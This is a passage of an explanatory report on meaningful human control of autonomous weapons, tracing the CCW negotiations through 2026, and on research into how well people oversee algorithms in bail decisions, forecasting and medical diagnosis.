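The other argument that would still hold if machines were better concerns responsibility. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. Santoro replies that armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate crimes, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. The two positions are compatible if someone can have meaningful control without approving each attack.

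In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons.

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
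- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy radars but wants no attacks near hospitals. After the launch, the enemy moves a radar onto a hospital roof. If the drone detects the hospital and breaks off the attack, it tracks the commander's reasons even while she is asleep. If she was trained on the drone, knows the situations in which it fails and accepts responsibility for sending it, the result also traces back to her. Both conditions hold even though nobody was in or on the loop when the drone turned away.

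In everyday moral judgments, people trace responsibility to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Even if everyone knows which officer laid a landmine, it fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A weapon can fail both conditions even with a person at the trigger. An operator with twenty seconds to approve a target may not understand how the software found it, and may approve it even when her commander's reasons require her to reject it.

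Davidovic gives another reason to doubt that a person's approval amounts to control. In CODE, an American project for groups of cooperating drones, the operator draws the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. But engineers test such systems together with their operators. If operators keep rejecting correct targets, for example because an object nearby looks like a school bus, the engineers may change the display or the training until the operators accept them. This improves accuracy, but it also means the engineers have partly designed the operator's judgment in advance.

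The Delft account's two conditions do not settle whose reasons a weapon should track when those of the designer, the commander and the legislature conflict. They also set no threshold for how reliably the weapon must track them. Tracing gets harder with machines that learn, because their makers may be ignorant of much that goes on inside them, as Turing predicted in 1950.

Under the tracking condition, a weapon that recognises hospitals more reliably is under better human control, so technical progress can increase control as well as threaten it. This consequence is awkward for both sides of the debate. The account does not rely on human operators being superior to machines, but it gives campaigners less than many of them want, because a well-designed weapon could meet its conditions while choosing people to kill by itself.

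### What states agreed in 2019

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, first met in 2017. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

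The United States objected to "control" as the standard and argued for "judgment" instead, which it said people could exercise without manually controlling the weapon. Its 2018 paper pointed out that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the weapon recommended. Article 36 had used nearly the same example to explain why control must be meaningful. The disagreement was partly over words, but "control" suggests a continuing power to direct or stop the weapon, while a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch.

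In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that avoided the choice. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. "Human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The word "control" appears only in the phrase "command and control".

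The principles are close to the argument from responsibility, which was the easiest one for states with opposing views of the technology to agree on. None of the principles depends on people being better than machines at choosing targets.

### The experts' draft of December 2025

In 2023 the members asked the experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. By the version of 18 December 2025, the standard for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). It combined the campaigners' word "control" with the Americans' word "judgement", and "context-appropriate" was close to the Americans' "appropriate".

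The draft stated that such judgment and control "is needed" for the weapons' use to comply with international law. It listed what states should do to ensure it:

- Keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
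- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that the weapons can be switched off in time, or that they destroy or disable themselves.
- Confine them to a defined area and to military objects.

None of these measures required a person to approve each attack, so the draft contained no human-in-the-loop requirement. A commander could carry out most of them before launch. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked delegations whether human judgment and control could be exercised indirectly in this way, before the system selects a target.

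The drafters gave legal reasons for human control, writing that the laws of war impose obligations on states and people, "not on machines". They also asked states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, so they did not assume that operators would judge well. But someone still had to assess whether the effects of the machine's choices were lawful, which requires at least enough skill to recognise when they are not.

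### "Control and human judgment"

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked them to keep the paragraph on judgment and control together with its specific measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it. In a separate August paper, the ICRC (2026) went further and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

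The text became weaker during the week. On Thursday the chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He moved the argument over the human role to an informal session.

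The negotiations produced the phrase "control and human judgment". In this new order, "human" describes only the judgment, so the phrase on its own could allow a machine to do the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the report's description of these weapons as combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description depends on what a system can do, whatever it was designed for. Sari warns that it might therefore include sensors and software merely because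 they could feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that lawyers may then have to review them as parts of one.

A weapon falls outside the description if people choose a "specific group of targets" for it. The chair explained that this means something like a particular formation the attackers have identified, not a whole class of targets. The Pentagon made almost the same distinction in 2023, when it excluded a model of tank from its definition of a target group.

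Delegations interpreted the agreed words very differently. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. States gave their views the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Convention's review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. Italy described the control as direct or indirect. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply it, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the subjects still missing included limits on a system's ability to change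 its own mission.

Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. It also told the meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce humanitarian harm, an argument close to Arkin's. But Arkin had made his claim conditional on evidence that robots could obey the law, whereas Russia used the expected benefits to argue against new restrictions.

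Governments therefore agree on less than the shared phrase suggests. They agree that people must remain responsible and that a weapon's use must comply with the law, but not on how much a person must know or be able to do while the weapon is operating. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

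### The Seventh Review Conference

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported the vote and two competing timetables. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

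The vote overstates support for a treaty because an "instrument" need not be binding. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was much lower than 163, and it included states only open to negotiating a binding text.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on the 21st, a day late. Members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the legal news site Jurist reported. They gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

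The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had published a warning during the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted.

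The new mandate is still stronger than the old one, since the experts must now work on an instrument, not just elements of one, and recommend its legal form. But the Convention's members will decide on that recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they blocked the treaty mandate in 2026. The members last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

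## 2015 to 2026: studies of people overseeing algorithms

Diplomats in Geneva debated human control with little evidence of how well people supervise machines. Psychologists and economists have collected such evidence, mostly from tasks very different from war. They have also tested whether people believe they judge better than algorithms.

### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read facts from past students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each student had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

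Some people first made 15 practice forecasts about students and saw how accurate those forecasts were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result earned them a dollar.

The model's forecasts were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had just seen it forecast more accurately than they did. The same happened in a task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when people chose between the model and a stranger.

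People were less forgiving of the model's mistakes than of human ones. Their confidence in the model fell after they saw it err, but seeing their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. They may also have expected too much of the model. In one experiment, the task was to rank the 50 American states by number of airline passengers. People with no experience of the task thought the model would rank about 30 states exactly right, but it got only six.

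Before seeing any forecasts, people had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so these results do not show a general belief in human superiority. When asked about particular abilities, they thought people were better at learning from mistakes and finding underrated candidates, and the model was better at weighing information consistently. These answers were much like Fitts's list.

### When people prefer the algorithm

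Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust an algorithm more than other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is then given the advice that he weighs 163, and settles on 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. In each experiment, the researchers gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label.

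| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled as an algorithm's advice | Weight when labelled as people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting the chart position of songs | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 researchers who specialize in human judgment to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice. Legislators could make the same mistake, since even specialists did.

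The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

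Overseers are often experts who have seen the machine err and have their own opinions, so all three reasons for distrusting it apply to them. Human-in-the-loop requirements therefore tend to give the power to override a machine to the people most likely to overuse it. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, has the opposite effect, and these experiments do not show which tendency is stronger in a particular job.

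*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A limited power to override could therefore improve decisions by persuading people to use a good algorithm, even if their changes don't correct its errors.

### Moral decisions and public opinion

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making these decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. They found machines more acceptable when limited to giving advice, which is roughly the limit that a human-in-the-loop requirement imposes.

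People seem to object to machines deciding, not to the quality of their moral reasoning. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Gray and others, Americans rated moral advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from the New York Times's ethics columnist.

Public opinion is divided on less morally charged decisions. The law article *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a person for a range of decisions about them, particularly when the algorithm offered a practical advantage. Respondents in *In Praise of Computation* split about equally between the two. *Do People Like Algorithms?* found that at least a third of respondents clearly preferred one or the other, and that brief information did not change their preference. Legislators who require human decisions because the public wants them therefore have a stronger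 case for moral decisions than for routine ones.

### Bail judges and risk scores

How people use their judgment matters more than what they believe about it. Bail decisions are a good test because the law gives judges a narrow aim that researchers can measure. Judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who miss court or get arrested again.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk and recommend release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% of its recommendations overall.

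A strict judge will see fewer released defendants go wrong simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. They take a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants, and count how many of those released miss court or get arrested.
2. They suppose that the algorithm had also released 80%, starting with the lowest risk scores.
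3. Some of the people the algorithm would release are people whom judges jailed, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers use the trend from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.
4. If the judge's rate of misconduct is higher than the algorithm's, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

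On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no better than chance.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often in similar cases, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

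This is strong evidence against assuming that a typical judge improves on a risk score, but weaker evidence about judges who hear a case properly. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. Child-welfare workers, who had other information about the families, were better at spotting miscalculated scores.

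Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation may face less blame if the defendant commits a crime. A human-in-the-loop requirement meant to make a person answerable can therefore give that person a way to shift the blame.

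### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons.

The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

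| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but adding a person to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many human-in-the-loop rules require.

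In one experiment, an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks led to opposite results, depending on how good people were at each task.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse, a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred, while with birds their changes produced a net gain of 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

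If they are right, the operator-superiority assumption matters more to human-in-the-loop requirements than the break-even condition alone would suggest.

When choosing from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better when creating something, such as text or images (g = +0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Most human-in-the-loop requirements concern choices between fixed options, such as whether to approve a request, detain someone or fire a weapon.

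The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students, not trained overseers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and algorithm, because it is judged against the better of their two separate scores, which is more likely to have benefited from luck. Luck cannot fully explain the combinations' shortfall, since they comfortably beat the same standard in experiments where people alone did better than the algorithm alone.

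### Newer models

*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a follow-up by the same team, added studies of generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Fewer than one comparison in ten tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI.

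*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is a counterexample, because it found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker language model, raised their score by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. People scored higher with the AI than without it even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

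Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The result shows that a person can add something to a capable language model, but this advantage may not last as models improve. In chess, the human contribution disappeared as programs got stronger.

### Policies that assume oversight works

Legislators have rarely consulted evidence of this kind. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Crootof and her colleagues cite his survey when they count more than forty American policies, but his documents come from many countries, including Canada, Kenya and members of the EU.

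Green sorts the documents into three groups:

- **No solely automated decisions:** Twenty documents restrict decisions made without human involvement, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- **Human discretion:** Fourteen stress that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm. Ten of these concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare.
- **"Meaningful" involvement:** Seven require more than a rubber stamp. They suggest that the person should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider other information, but none defines the term precisely.

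Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these documents ask. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, jailing defendants despite an algorithm's recommendation to release them.

His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly defended a child-welfare score by pointing to their workers' willingness to use discretion. That discretion cannot justify these scores if people seldom use it well.

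Green writes that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He infers this from the documents; their drafters did not say it. The drafters more often appealed to human rights and dignity, and when they cited research, they usually did so to warn that people rely too much on algorithms. Green's first objection is strongest against policies that promise fewer errors. His second also applies to policies with other aims, because officials can use human oversight to excuse a bad system regardless of why the oversight was required. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm and its oversight before using it.

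Lawmakers may adopt such policies because they notice that algorithms are rigid and people are flexible, and conclude that adding a person will give them both consistency and flexibility. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname for Fitts's list. A combined system can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, with a slow person delaying a fast machine, or a biased person making a consistent one inconsistent.

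Warning the person overseeing an algorithm may not help much. The Wisconsin court required warnings to judges about the limits of risk scores, but such warnings had limited effects in an experiment that Crootof and her colleagues cite.

### Who takes the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent errors may still be held responsible for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this problem through several accidents, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

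A relief valve at the plant opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct display of the water level around the reactor core, and other readings suggested there was too much water. The operators shut off the pumps, and more than a third of the core's uranium melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the control room and the plant's management, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

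The plant would probably have been safer if nobody had been able to override the pumps. But the operators acted reasonably on what their instruments showed. A better display might have prevented the accident without taking away their power to intervene.

Certification can also make the person the only part of a system that can fail. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 handed control to the pilots after a mechanical fault, and the plane then crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but nobody certifies whether a pilot who has been monitoring for hours can do so.

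In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after failing to recognise her as a person. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that police might seek charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

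Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators blamed the software. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. She examined too few cases to show how often people wrongly blame operators.

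### Bad oversight or bad design

The best reply to these critics, and the view Crootof and her colleagues take, is that the failures come from poor design and training, not from oversight itself. They want lawmakers to decide what role the person should serve, and then regulate the whole system, including its displays, the person's training and workload, and the surrounding organisation. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this with some success.

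Several of the studies support the reply. Some bail judges improved on the algorithm. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those three showed an average gain, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

A re-analysis of the same data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that people do better with AI when they both receive explanations and learn whether their decisions were right. This may be why Vaccaro and her colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in general. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the re-analysis cannot establish that the feedback caused the improvement.

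Many real overseers cannot get such feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, nor does a loan officer who refuses an applicant find out whether the applicant would have repaid. They learn only about the mistakes they make by being too lenient, which may lead a judge to become too strict.

The reply convincingly explains accidents such as Three Mile Island, but it is a less convincing defence of human-in-the-loop requirements meant to improve accuracy. To justify those requirements, lawmakers have to show that better oversight is possible in the job they are regulating, which becomes harder as the machine improves. Better training can also fail to improve oversight if it mainly teaches people to agree with the machine.

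Angelova and her colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they did not test such training. Based on their evidence, the city would have fewer missed court dates and new arrests if its judges followed the algorithm and kept the release rate the same. But that policy would also prevent overrides by the six or so judges whose overrides improved outcomes.

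## 2018 to 2026: medical AI that matches or beats doctors

Researchers can find out who was right more easily in medicine than in bail decisions, because a missed cancer usually grows and later tests can confirm or rule out a diagnosis. They can also choose at random which doctors get help from AI.

Few medical studies compare the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of these studies use old images or written cases rather than patients under treatment.

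### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. Older second-reader software had not changed the number of human readers, whereas MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

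*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results of a trial in the Lancet. The trial's main outcome was the number of women diagnosed with an "interval cancer", one that appears within two years of a clear mammogram or before the next screening. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors' use of AI.

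| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, and the results comfortably met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes further, describing a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

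The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, and none with a single unaided radiologist. The trial shows that Swedish clinics can drop one of two readers for low-risk mammograms without apparent harm, but not whether the remaining reader improves on the software's results. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, though this also means the study is not evidence against replacing them.

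### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) did compare all three. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI program's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

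The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it would rate the abnormality as more likely in the correct patient about 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its estimate and a radiologist's would do so 88% of the time. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates gave answers about 18% closer to them, but were no more accurate on average than those who did not. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make radiologists more accurate.

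The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own but combined it badly with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a person updates a belief with an equation of this form:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the person's own reading)

A person who weighs the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they relied far too little on the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 20%, and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The correct answer is 67%, but a radiologist with these weights would give about 34%.

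The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This could explain why the AI made some answers worse, which underweighting cannot, because underweighting only makes people move too little in the right direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI usually gives about 60% for X-rays that look like this. If it gives 30% this time, she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent, she may compare 30% with the much lower rate in ordinary patients, count it as further evidence of disease, and raise her estimate.

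AI help improved radiologists' answers when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and made them worse when its estimate was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Their experiment used an algorithm from 2019 and gave participants only fifty practice examples, so it cannot show whether radiologists get better at using AI over years of work.

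Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, they at first rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. These results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but they do not show what the radiologists added, because nobody measured how patients would have fared if their treatment had been based on the software's findings alone.

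### Diagnosis from written cases

In late 2023, 50 American physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference works. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, scored the physicians on their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

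The trial became well known because it compared doctors without the model, doctors with it, and the model alone, and because a doctor who copied the model's answers would have done better than most of the doctors who consulted it. The researchers suggested that the physicians had not known how to question the model, whereas the researchers had written and refined the prompt used when it worked alone. They warned against using the model without a doctor. In the trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered, so the model never had to work out what to ask.

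A harder test used the records of real patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which Science published in revised form in April 2026, compared a model's second opinions with those of experienced physicians. Reviewers judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of 76 cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

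This is good evidence that the operator-superiority assumption fails for diagnosis from a written record. It is weaker evidence about doctors at the bedside, who can see that a patient is grey and sweating. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. The emergency comparison also did not test physicians working with the model.

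### AI with patients in clinics

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic first discussed their symptoms by text with AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it, but never had to. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, reported that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' and its treatment plans about as safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

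The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the study compared AI alone with clinicians who had AI, and it included no unaided clinicians. It also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. The clinicians' advantage in practicality still matters because a diagnostic score does not measure what a particular patient can do and afford.

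The largest tests of doctors using language models took place in Kenya, at clinics run by Penda Health, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three-year diplomas. AI Consult software reads their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

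Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI decision support improved patients' outcomes, in a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but either result could be due to chance. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses, so the software may have had a benefit too small to detect in patients who mostly recover anyway.

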